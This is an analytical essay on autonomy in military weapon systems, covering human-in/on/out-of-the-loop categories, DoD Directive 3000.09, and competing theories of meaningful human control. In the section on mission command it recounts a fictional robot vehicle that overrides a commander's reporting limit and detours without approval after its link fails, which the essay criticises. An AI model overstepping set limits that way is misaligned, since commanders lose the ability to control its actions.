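# Whether autonomy removes the human from military systems or changes the human's role

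## What autonomy and the loop mean

Autonomy is a machine's ability to do a task with less human interaction than a manually operated machine would need. Armed forces have used it for decades in autopilots, homing missiles and ship-mounted guns that fire on incoming missiles, and more recently in drones whose software can pick out a vehicle in a video image. Autonomy comes in degrees and applies to particular functions, such as steering or aiming, so a weapon can be highly autonomous in one function and not at all in another.

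Some argue that autonomy in military systems removes the human from the decision to strike. Others argue that it moves the human's work to design, planning, command and supervision. A more sceptical view is that a person stays at the console but no longer decides anything that matters. The dispute is hard to follow because engineers, campaigners and defence ministries use the same few words in different senses. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system.

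### Two families of definition

Tim McFarland, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, sorted definitions of autonomy into two families in the 2015 volume of the *International Review of the Red Cross*. The first defines autonomy by how the machine interacts with people. In the standard example, the roboticist George Bekey describes an autonomous system as one that can operate in the real world for extended periods without any form of external control. The second family defines autonomy as a capability of the machine. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, describes a capability that lets some action of a system be automatic or, within programmed limits, self-governing. Under this approach, autonomy depends on whether the machine can select its own behaviour and how wide the limits are.

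A system can be highly independent of human control but not very capable, or the reverse. A buried mine may lie for thirty years with nobody controlling it, which makes it highly autonomous on Bekey's wording, yet all it can do is close a switch under pressure. A drone that plots its own course around enemy jamming while a pilot watches the screen, ready to take over, is far more capable but less autonomous on that wording.

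Definitions of autonomy based on human interaction differ in how much involvement they allow. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, surveyed the literature and found definitions that require a machine to work "without continuous" human involvement, without direct involvement, or without any human input. A drone whose operator checks in every ten minutes would meet the first definition but not the last. Pittman also found a computational usage, in which autonomy means learning and adapting, and a defence usage, in which it means carrying out a planned mission and handling unexpected events without outside control.

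US weapons policy mostly belongs to the interaction family. The Congressional Research Service points out that the policy's definitions depend on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. A crude weapon can therefore count as autonomous even if a very sophisticated one does not.

### The control loop

The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. A control loop has sensors that measure something, a controller that compares the measurement with a goal and computes a command, and actuators that carry out the command. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats.

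If a target bears 40 degrees and the barrel of a ship's gun turret points at 30, the error is 10 degrees. The controller runs the motor in the direction that reduces the error, quickly while the error is large and slowly as it shrinks, and a sensor on the turret ring sends the new bearing back to the controller. This cycle repeats many times a second, and the correction never quite finishes because the target keeps moving. In an old hand-worked turret, the gunner was the controller, watching the target and constantly turning the cranks to correct the aim.

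A larger loop around this small one determines what to aim at and whether to fire. Military writers usually describe it as the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised to explain air combat. For the turret, observing means picking up an object on radar. Orienting means working out what the object is, whose it is and where it is heading. Deciding means choosing whether to shoot, and acting means turning the barrel and firing. The controller's role in the loop covers orienting and deciding.

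Software can take the gunner's place. The radar signal then goes to a computer as well as, or instead of, a screen. The program compares the object's speed, height and heading with stored values, and if they match those of an incoming missile, it calculates an aim point and sends the command to fire. The barrel, motors and radar may be unchanged, but the gunner no longer supplies a command in each cycle. The engineers who write the comparison and the officers who set the values now have to make the judgement that the gunner used to make on seeing the object, and they have to make it before any of them has seen the object. McFarland takes this as a sign that autonomy modifies the human relationship with a weapon rather than ending it.

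### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Some writers would call the software-run turret merely automatic. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, quotes the robotics professor Noel Sharkey, who distinguishes automatic from autonomous robots by the surroundings they work in. An automatic robot follows a pre-programmed sequence or moves in a structured environment, like an arm painting cars in a factory. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in an open, unstructured environment and adjusts its movements to what its sensors pick up. On that basis, Human Rights Watch classed the existing guns and missile batteries that shoot down rockets as automatic, and as a step toward the fully autonomous weapons it wanted banned.

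In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) report that "automatic" commonly refers to simple mechanical responses, "automated" to more complex systems that follow rules, and "autonomous" to machines with some ability to learn. They doubt that these distinctions hold in practice. Machines differ by degree in how often they need an operator, how well they cope with an uncertain environment, and how many of a mission's decisions they can handle, and a machine may rate high on one of these and low on another.

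The doubts seem well founded. The sky over a warship may hold airliners and friendly helicopters as well as missiles, so it is hardly a structured environment, and Sharkey's test does not settle the case of the turret as neatly as Human Rights Watch assumed. The learning test has a different weakness. It describes how the machine got its rules for recognising a target, but not whether anyone can stop it from acting on them. If a turret has no button to hold fire, the operator is in the same position whether its rules are hand-written or learned.

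### Ten levels

A finer scale came from undersea work. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were studying remotely operated submersibles, listed ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In compressed form, with the loop terms added:

| Level | The computer's part | The person's part | Human's place |
|---|---|---|---|
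| 1 | Carries out what the person has settled | Does all the deciding | In the loop |
| 2–3 | Works out the options; at level 3 also suggests one | Chooses, free to ignore the suggestion | In the loop |
| 4 | Selects an action | Takes the action or leaves it | In the loop |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses | In the loop |
| 6 | Selects an action, gives notice in time for a veto, then carries it out | May stop it | On the loop |
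| 7 | Does the whole job, then reports | Learns of it afterwards | Out of the loop |
| 8–9 | Does the whole job; reports on request (8) or when its own program calls for a report (9) | May never learn of it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Also determines whether to do the job at all | None | Out of the loop |

Most of the argument about weapons concerns the step from level 5 to level 6. The computer's calculation can be identical at both, but if the operator does nothing, the weapon does not fire at level 5 but does at level 6. At level 7 the person has no part in the decision to fire, at least for that shot. A supervisor who hears of the first engagement only after it is over may still be in time to stop the second, so the label for a weapon that fires repeatedly depends on whether it describes a single shot or the whole action.

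Engineers have criticised scales of this kind. The Defense Science Board reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and judged them counter-productive because they draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator, and wrongly imply that a designer can fix one level for a vehicle for an entire mission. Pittman thinks levels are useful for comparing systems, but concedes that a machine may behave more or less independently in the field than the level its designers assigned on paper, and that an outside observer has no established way of measuring its independence. Sheridan and Verplank's list can still describe one decision at one moment, but it works badly as a label for a weapon.

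One reason is that a weapon performs several functions, which Firlej and Taeihagh divide into mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. A precision-guided bomb moves, detonates and sometimes navigates by itself, but a person has picked its target. The South Korean SGR-1 sentry gun, built for the border with the North, stands still and detects people with its own sensors, but a soldier decides whether it fires. A surveillance drone may take off, follow its waypoints and fly home after losing contact, all at level 7 or above, while its missiles stay at level 5. Few people object to the automatic landing. They argue about the "critical functions" of selecting a target and applying force to it.

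The level of autonomy can also change during a flight. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it dives onto a target and explodes. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), early versions could keep pursuing a target the operator had selected even after the data link failed. The operator can call off the dive only while the link works. The Defense Science Board also said that the split between human and computer varies by level of command as well as by phase of the mission. A drone's operator may have nothing left to decide in the last minute of an attack that a commander planned in detail the day before.

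### In, on and out of the loop

In 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic sorted robotic weapons into three groups. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both under the supervision of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch called every weapon in the third group "fully autonomous", along with any human-on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. The label therefore depends on how much the supervisor can actually do as well as on how the weapon is built.

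The same month, November 2012, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The current text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline in June for an update, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording is the latest available. It has three categories:

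- An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, after someone has switched it on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, had "a human operator".
- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous one whose design lets operators intervene and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
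- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" of an operator's choosing.

The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, so "select" does not imply deliberation here. Separately from these categories, the directive requires that every such weapon allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

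The Pentagon's categories only partly match the loop terms. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the directive's term "autonomous" includes supervised weapons, so it covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems. Weapons that Pentagon documents call "autonomous" therefore often have a person watching them.

Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with "semi-autonomous", but this match is also inexact, because an operator need not approve each strike by a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive's definition includes fire-and-forget missiles that lock on to a target after launch, provided that the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the missile's sensor will find only the targets they chose. It also allows the operator to choose a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and let the weapon time its own shots. The group has to be discrete, so a general class of target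 or a particular model of tank does not qualify.

It is less clear how discrete the selected targets must be. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts had spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks that probably belonged to the formation, the directive's wording does not make clear whether an operator has selected them. That determines whether the weapon is acting as a semi-autonomous or an autonomous one.

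A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A capable weapon under tight rules therefore seems to fit both definitions. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril markets with an operator "on the loop". It can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each engagement. Users keep the drone at level 5, although it could work at level 6 or higher.

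Imprecise use of "in the loop" adds to the confusion. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says the directive keeps a human operator "in the loop", but its text allows weapons that need no further approval once someone has switched them on.

It is also unclear which parts of a system count as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that people still read the directive with a drone or missile in mind, when the command software that directs hundreds of them may be selecting the targets. It wants the definition to cover that software. There is a good case for this under the directive's own functional test, because if a program on a server picks a target and sends a simple munition to it with no person involved, the program and munition together have selected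 and engaged a target, even though the munition only flew to a set of coordinates.

### One battery in three modes

An air-defence battery can run in all three modes with the same equipment, which helps show how they differ. Suppose one guards a base against rockets and mortar shells, using a radar, a computer, a set of guns and a console with one operator. In every mode, the radar detects an object, the computer works out its path and whether it will land inside the base, and the guns can fire on a signal.

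When a human is in the loop, the computer displays a recommendation and the guns don't fire until the operator presses a key. Israel's Iron Dome worked this way when Human Rights Watch described it in 2012. The system sent a proposed response to an operator, who had to decide almost immediately whether to give the command. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In the Pentagon's terms, this mode is semi-autonomous because the operator selects each target.

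Once a switch is turned, the guns fire unless the operator stops them. The human is now on the loop, at level 6, and the battery is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Germany's Mantis system came close to this. It could open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away, which left at most that long to prevent the first burst. According to one description, the operator "only has to monitor" the process. Human Rights Watch found its sources unclear on whether monitoring included the power to override. If it did not, the operator could only watch, and Mantis belonged in the third mode.

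In the third mode, the operator activates the battery and goes to a shelter, or the console has no means of holding fire. The human is out of the loop, at level 7 or beyond, and the battery is an autonomous weapon without supervision. People still choose the site, the arc of sky to cover, and the speeds and paths that count as a threat, and they turn the battery on, but they do nothing more once an object appears. For approval purposes, the Department of Defense counts a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous, so the battery would count as autonomous even on days when an operator approved every shot.

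The position of the switch also matters under international humanitarian law, the rules that govern armed conflict. The law requires those who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish civilians from fighters, to refrain from attacks they expect to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. If a helicopter carrying wounded civilians strays into the battery's arc and the computer wrongly classes it as a threat, the operator in the first mode has to recognise the mistake and withhold approval. In the second mode, the operator has to recognise it and press the stop key before the guns fire. In the third, the helicopter's safety depends on the settings that engineers and officers chose before it took off.

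## The view that the human's role changes

Some lawyers and engineers think that people stay involved in everything an autonomous weapon does, but that they do their part earlier and in different jobs. For example, when an air-defence battery fires with nobody at its console, the people who chose its settings have already determined what it will fire at.

McFarland's 2015 article makes the argument in legal terms. It goes roughly like this:

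1. A machine's autonomy is a relation between the machine and its operator. It describes how much the operator has to do while the machine works.
2. What the machine does when left alone depends on what developers built, what mission planners loaded into it, and where and when a commander sent it.
3. More autonomy therefore changes who makes the choices about force, and when, but people still make them.
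4. So autonomy modifies the relation between people and a weapon without ever severing it, and "complete" autonomy does not exist.

McFarland gives the example of a drone programmed to fire at a person if its software matches the face to the wanted one with more than 95 per cent confidence. In McFarland's view, somebody had already decided that a 95 per cent match was good enough. The drone applies that person's rule, rather than deciding for itself whom to kill, both when it fires at a score of 96 and when it holds fire at 94. In one respect the human choice has become more explicit, because someone has to give the drone a number, while a sniper ordered to shoot only after a positive identification has to judge what "positive" means.

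However, the person who chose the number had not seen the face. They chose a policy for every face the drone might encounter, without knowing which faces those would be.

The premises are hard to fault. Even a weapon that nobody can call back was made in a factory and launched on someone's order. But the conclusion also covers a mine that has lain in the ground for thirty years, because people built it, buried it and chose the pressure that sets it off. If the relation between people and weapon persists even in that case, its presence cannot show whether a weapon is well or badly controlled. Judging which weapons are acceptable requires a further claim about how good the relation has to be.

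### What the engineers found

Engineers reached a similar position by studying how people work with machines. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2012 that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", and that the software contains designers' limits on what they delegate to the computer. The board was arguing against the fear that computers would act uncontrolled, which it thought was slowing the adoption of useful technology. The phrase "at some level" is loose enough to include a commander who approved the plan the day before.

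The board's more useful contribution was a way to record how thinking tasks are divided between people and computers. It described three posts on a drone mission: an operator who controls the vehicle and its sensors, a section leader who plans and replans for several vehicles, and a mission commander who assesses the wider situation and handles contingencies. Designers can give each task at each post to the person, the computer or both, and the division can change during the mission. McFarland quotes the board on people and machines interchanging "initiative and roles". For example, when a drone follows its own waypoints, its operator can study the video, and if a new target appears, the section leader can take over the route.

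These changes have drawbacks. According to the board, automation gives more precise results in situations that designers understood, but makes the whole system more brittle in others. Poorly considered designs had led to higher training costs, avoidable collateral damage and failures that investigators attributed to "human error". In the wars of the 2000s, troops often first learned to use autonomous systems in combat, and units needed extra staff to work around the machines' limitations.

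The board's report prompted *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), which attacks the idea of an autonomous system more directly. According to the University of Colorado's page on the paper, the myths include the beliefs that full autonomy would remove the need for people and machines to collaborate and that more autonomous machines are simple substitutes for people. Another myth is that autonomy is a single quantity. Clark's summary, *The 7 Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems*, explains that the paper separates self-sufficiency, or how well a machine can look after itself, from self-directedness, or how far it runs without others steering it. A drone that can recharge and repair itself but flies only where its operator steers is self-sufficient but not self-directed. The reverse is largely true of a drone that picks its own route for twenty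 minutes, until its battery dies and a soldier has to fetch it. A "fully autonomous" machine would have to be completely self-sufficient and completely self-directed, and it is hard to think of one that is.

*Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) rejects the beliefs that automation reduces errors and the need for personnel and training. Operators of automated equipment have the extra work of monitoring it.

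David Mindell, a pilot who is also a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the historical case for this view in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). Hathaway's review quotes three myths from the book. The myth of linear progress is that technology moves from direct human involvement to remote presence and then to full autonomy. The myth of replacement is that machines take over human jobs one for one, whereas automation tends to make a task more complex and often adds to the workload. The myth of full autonomy is that robots can operate entirely on their own. Mindell would rather ask where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when.

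The defence writer P. W. Singer wrote of technologies "moving rapidly toward pushing humans out of the loop". In a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, Mindell replied that there is no evidence this is a natural evolution, and that people are moving into closer contact with their machines. The military example in Mindell's book is the Predator, an American drone whose crew flies it from a distant ground station. In an extract titled *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own*, he writes that the nature of the military professions changes when the human body is no longer present in the fight.

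These writers make a good case that automation does not simply remove people. But the Predator's crew, though its role has changed, still approves each missile, so the example cannot show what happens to the decision to fire when nobody approves it. Mindell also told IEEE Spectrum, in *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century*, that there is no natural kind of progress and that people choose which kind to make. If so, they can also choose to build weapons that work without an operator, and the history of the Predator gives no assurance that they won't.

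### Tracking and tracing

This view also holds that control exercised in advance can be enough. The most influential theory supporting this claim is by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who in 2018 tried to say what "meaningful human control" requires. Campaigners had used the phrase for five years without a detailed account of it. Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher who disputes part of the theory, quotes its two conditions in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*.

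The first condition, *tracking*, is that a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, including plain facts such as whether an object is a tank. The second, *tracing*, is that it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one relevant person's proper moral understanding.

In the example of the air-defence battery and the helicopter carrying wounded civilians, the wounded are a reason not to fire. The battery tracks that reason if it holds fire when the helicopter appears, perhaps because its software recognises helicopters or because an officer has closed that part of the sky to it. Tracing requires that someone, such as the officer who switched the battery on, understood what it could and could not recognise and the consequences of a mistake. Neither condition requires a person at the console when the guns fire, and a person there who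 did not understand the battery would not satisfy tracing.

Control in advance can therefore count as meaningful under this theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adapt well enough to the morally relevant features of their surroundings.

Wood thinks that requiring a weapon to track reasons asks too much, and gives the counterexample of an office thermostat set to 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and will fall ill if the room is too cold, so the thermostat's owner has a moral reason to turn up the heat. The thermostat cannot detect that reason, but it is plainly under the owner's control. If the colleague falls ill, it is because the owner forgot to adjust it. Wood adds that international law does not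 require weapons to track reasons, because under the law people, not weapons, are supposed to make the decisions.

The thermostat example shows that a device can be under control without detecting moral reasons. It is less clear that this refutes the tracking condition, because much depends on what counts as the system. If the system is only the thermostat, the condition is too strict, but if it also includes the owner and the owner's habit of checking who is coming, the cold room is a failure of tracking even though the device worked perfectly. The second reading suits weapons better. A battery that cannot recognise an ambulance helicopter could still be part of a system that tracks the relevant reasons, provided that somebody reliably closes the flight path. It would no longer be part of such a system if flights changed and nobody told the battery's crew.

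### Directives and command

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a way of organising such advance decisions in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She starts from the problem of time. Some systems act faster than a person can follow, as in defence against cyberattacks. Others, like a surveillance craft crossing an ocean, do almost nothing for weeks, and the person watching stops paying attention. In a swarm, too many machines act at once. In all these cases a supervisor may be present and still have little idea what is going on.

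Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. The military counterpart is an *advance control directive*, which a commander signs before a machine goes out of contact. It describes the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions and actions it may carry out, the applicable legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It also separates the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorised, and specifies what the machine must record for later review.

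One of the less controversial uses Devitt mentions is a torpedo sent to disable a ship. Its directive might name the stretch of sea, describe the sound of the target's engines and list the conditions under which the torpedo must shut itself down. Before signing, the commander would work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. The simulation would slow down a cyber defence system so that people could examine each step, and speed up an ocean patrol so that they could see a pattern in it. The aim is to do the slow, deliberate thinking when nobody is under attack.

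A patient's directive carries little weight if the patient signed it after one hurried conversation or on the basis of misleading information. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders and argues that a commander who has received only part of the relevant information has not really authorised what follows.

Devitt acknowledges, though, that the medical record is discouraging. Advance directives have been of some use to dementia patients, and to elderly patients in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a large body of evidence has not linked them to outcomes that matter. Illnesses develop in ways that patients and doctors did not discuss. War should be at least as hard to foresee, since an enemy is trying to upset the plan. Devitt replies that engineers can limit a machine to a few functions, and that it will not depart from what was agreed. This is a fair point about obedience,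 but the medical directives mostly failed because circumstances changed, and a machine that sticks rigidly to its instructions could make that problem worse.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, want machines that can adapt. They borrow from *mission command*, a practice with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, in which the commander states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Devitt would have the commander authorise a set of well-bounded actions, whereas Hepworth and colleagues would have the commander delegate authority within an overall intent. A machine could then split up its task and pass parts of it to other machines. Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision gives the enemy a radio link to jam and sacrifices the speed that makes the machine useful.

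Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 or 3 per cent, and it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle sends a message, but the message doesn't get through and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should, because the vehicle served the commander's larger purpose.

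That was probably the right thing to do for the casualty, but the story is troubling as a model for control in advance. The commander set a limit, and the software relaxed it when the link failed. If the machine were armed and the limit were the edge of a village, the same behaviour would defeat the limit's purpose. A commander can let a human lieutenant bend an order partly because the two share training and a sense of what the order was for. Hepworth and colleagues accept that this kind of mutual trust does not carry over to machines. They also say that their approach aims to shape a machine's behaviour through constraints and preferences rather than to predict its actions, which may not always be possible.

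### A defence of weapons that nobody can stop

Wood argues that even in the hardest case, a weapon that is out of the loop ("off the loop" in his wording), there can still be meaningful human control. He also argues that requiring human control over each attack is effectively a ban. Such a rule would prohibit many anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades. It might also prohibit ordinary weapons that scatter explosives over an area, since nobody controls where each piece lands.

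Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the *policy loop*, in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks human involvement in the policy loop is what matters.

An anti-tank weapon with radar, microphones and ground-vibration sensors might be able to tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. An officer who knows this can make a mistake less likely in several ways. The weapon's fuel and explosive charge already limit how far it can go and how much it can destroy. The officer can also keep it away from farmland and building sites, send it at night, when tanks may be moving but farmers are not working, or set a timer to switch it off after an hour. Other options are to require several sensors to agree before it fires, add a camera where heavy civilian vehicles are likely, load a list of markings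 it must not strike, or turn off the vibration sensor over soft ground, where it would pick up little. Each of these measures limits what the weapon can do without putting a person in the firing loop.

Wood holds that the officer was in control even if the weapon still hits a bulldozer. He compares the officer to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are shooting. The soldier intends to hit only the enemies, but knows that a civilian might be inside and accepts that risk. The grenade's blast is partly random, yet nobody concludes that the soldier had no control over it. Wood calls a machine that lets people carry out their intentions in this way *will-extending*. He contrasts it with *will-offloading* systems, which lead people to hand over their judgement. His typical example is software that recommends targets. In his view, a carefully launched weapon that nobody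 can recall may be under better control than one whose operator approves whatever the computer suggests.

The defence applies only if the people who launch the weapon act in good faith and are competent, meaning they understand it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. Deployments should also be narrowly limited in space and time, and Wood rules out weapons that keep learning in the field. These conditions permit much less use of autonomous weapons than the slogan "control without oversight" suggests.

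He also uses "control" somewhat inconsistently. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it with criminal negligence. This standard makes control easy to have, and it usefully prevents reckless people from escaping blame by pleading ignorance. Elsewhere he makes control depend on competence and reasonable foresight, which is harder to achieve. Only the harder standard gives a civilian near the target any protection, so the defence should have to meet that one.

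### Influence and control

All these accounts can show that people shaped what a weapon did. That falls short of showing that any particular person controlled it.

Suppose McFarland's drone kills the wrong man. A company trained the face-matching software and set its match threshold at 95 per cent. An intelligence officer supplied the photograph, a planner chose the district and a two-hour window, and a sergeant launched the drone. The engineers knew that the software did badly at dusk, but not that anyone would use it then. The planner knew the hour, but not that dusk was a problem. The intelligence officer knew that the photograph was nine years old, but assumed the software could still match it. The sergeant knew none of this. Every premise of McFarland's argument is true here, since human choices fixed everything the drone did, but tracing fails because none of these people understood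 enough to foresee the mistake.

Hepworth and colleagues say that the deployment of a weapon always results from a chain of decisions, and that "a chain of responsibility is always present". The first claim is right, but the second doesn't follow from it, because a chain of people who each made a sensible choice on partial information may include nobody who controlled the result. Their proposal to secure accountability at the level of the military unit may help with discipline and training, but it doesn't ensure that anyone controls the result.

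Devitt does better on this point because she wants to tie the decision to a specific commander who has all the relevant facts. In the example, that commander would have had to ask about dusk and the age of the photograph before signing. More senior officers would need at least a summary understanding of each directive in force. This could work for a single type of torpedo, but it gets harder with a force of several thousand machines of various kinds, which is the future she takes from the military writer Mick Ryan. Someone could still sign every directive, but the signature would be weaker and weaker evidence of what that person understood.

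### Rules that nobody wrote

The word "match" is also a problem in the drone example, because a person chose the figure of 95 per cent but nobody wrote down what makes two faces match.

In the software-run gun turret, officers can read the stored values for speed, height and heading, and argue about them. By contrast, developers of face-recognition software usually collect many labelled photographs and run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce its errors on the photographs. The finished program turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. The developers chose the photographs and the procedure, but training produced the rule that separates a match from a non-match, and they may be unable to say why one stranger scores 96 and another 60. McFarland's reply that whoever set the rule made the choice therefore applies only to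 the threshold.

The confidence threshold means less than it seems to. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence that an enemy truck is ahead. The figure describes how well the image fits the model, and may be a reasonable guide in good light and familiar surroundings. In fog, the same software might identify every vehicle as a truck. If an enemy fooled it with cardboard cut-outs of wheels, it might still report 95 per cent.

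One reply is that people can test a program even if they can't read it. Soldiers rely on dogs and medicines without being able to explain how either works, because they know how often each fails. Testing can likewise establish how often a face matcher accepts the wrong person. The results continue to apply to the version in use if the program stops learning before it leaves the factory, but a program that keeps changing soon differs from the one that was tested. Wood's exclusion of learning in the field therefore matters a great deal.

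Limits on area also help. Suppose tests find one false match for every 1,000 strangers, and the drone always recognises the wanted man when it sees him. Over a market where he is one of 10,000 people, it would match him and about ten others, so about ten in eleven matches would be wrong. Over a compound where he lives with twenty other people, the expected number of false matches is 0.02, and a match would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The software and the threshold are the same in both places. The improvement comes mostly from the choice of area, which a person can make without understanding how the software recognises a face.

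This is the best evidence for the view that people can control a weapon before launch, but it also shows that such control depends on the planner's knowledge of the place staying accurate until the drone fires. If the wanted man left the compound yesterday, every match there is wrong, however good the software. The planner's knowledge may still hold after an hour but could be worthless after a week. Short time limits therefore matter as much as limits on area, and the case for control in advance weakens quickly for weapons that roam widely or wait a long time for a target.

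Test results have a similar weakness. A rate of one in 1,000 holds for conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy has good reason to create different ones. Combining several kinds of sensor makes deception harder, though Devitt notes that a creative adversary could plant false evidence across all of them. The final safeguard is the commander's decision about whether and when to launch, which depends on recognising when conditions fall outside what the tests covered. Devitt admits that it can be very hard to know in advance when a system is behaving in an untrustworthy way. If fog comes down after the launch of a weapon that can't be recalled, the commander may recognise the danger but be unable to do anything about it.

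## The view that autonomy removes the human from the decision that counts

Those who say that autonomy removes the human mostly accept that people design, program and launch every weapon. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, wrote in a 2013 UN report that people remain in a "wider loop", where they program a weapon's goals and decide whether to activate it. They object that once the weapon is active, no person judges whether to strike this particular target in these circumstances.

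The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold the law of armed conflict, defined autonomous weapon systems in May 2021 as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Under this definition, a person activates or launches the weapon, which then strikes when information from its sensors fits a "target profile", a general description such as the shape and heat of a type of tank. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, which target the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

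In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons because the technology can be rudimentary. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked. The ICRC also dislikes saying that weapons make decisions, because a person always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. McFarland could agree with all of this.

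### Facts that arise after activation

The law of armed conflict requires people to judge whether their attacks are lawful. The ICRC argues that with an autonomous weapon they have to do this before activation, because the weapon may then strike without further human action. They must be satisfied that every strike it could carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the weapon's area and at any time while it is active. A pilot who bombs one building has to assess one strike, but an officer who sends a weapon to hunt military trucks across a district for six hours has to consider every vehicle that might fit the target profile, including some that have not yet entered the district.

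Surrender is especially hard to assess in advance. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands is no longer a lawful target, and the change takes a second or two. There is also no single agreed gesture; the ICRC notes that Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. In sensor data, a soldier putting a weapon down may look much like one about to shoulder it. An officer who activated the weapon an hour earlier could not have known that this soldier would surrender.

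Proportionality also depends on later facts, because both the civilian harm and the military gain can change. Suppose a weapon is searching for a certain model of missile launcher. At noon the launcher is in an empty field, about to fire on a town. By four o'clock it has used up its missiles and its crew has parked it beside a crowded clinic. It fits the target profile equally well both times, but a strike that was lawful at noon would probably be unlawful at four.

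The ICRC accepts that if an air force sends several loitering munitions against radars as part of one planned attack on an air-defence system, the air force may judge the military value of each strike in light of the whole attack. This makes the military gain easier to forecast, but not the civilian harm.

Some of this case depends on the limits of technology. The ICRC holds that only people can reliably interpret a gesture of surrender in its context, and better software could weaken that claim. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded a group campaigning for robot arms control, makes an argument that doesn't depend on those limits. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that the rules of war implicitly give people a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case".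 His argument doesn't assume that machines have wills of their own, since he regards their instructions as almost entirely fixed and attributes most of their unpredictability to what their sensors pick up.

Whether the law already contains Asaro's duty depends partly on what counts as one "attack". If the weapon's whole mission is a single attack, a commander's judgement at launch might cover everything it does. The ICRC instead counts each engagement as a separate attack, which begins when someone activates the weapon. It acknowledges that others disagree and that states differ over which limits follow from existing law. Asaro's duty is therefore better understood as a proposal for what the law should require than as a settled rule.

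### Artillery, mines and forecasts

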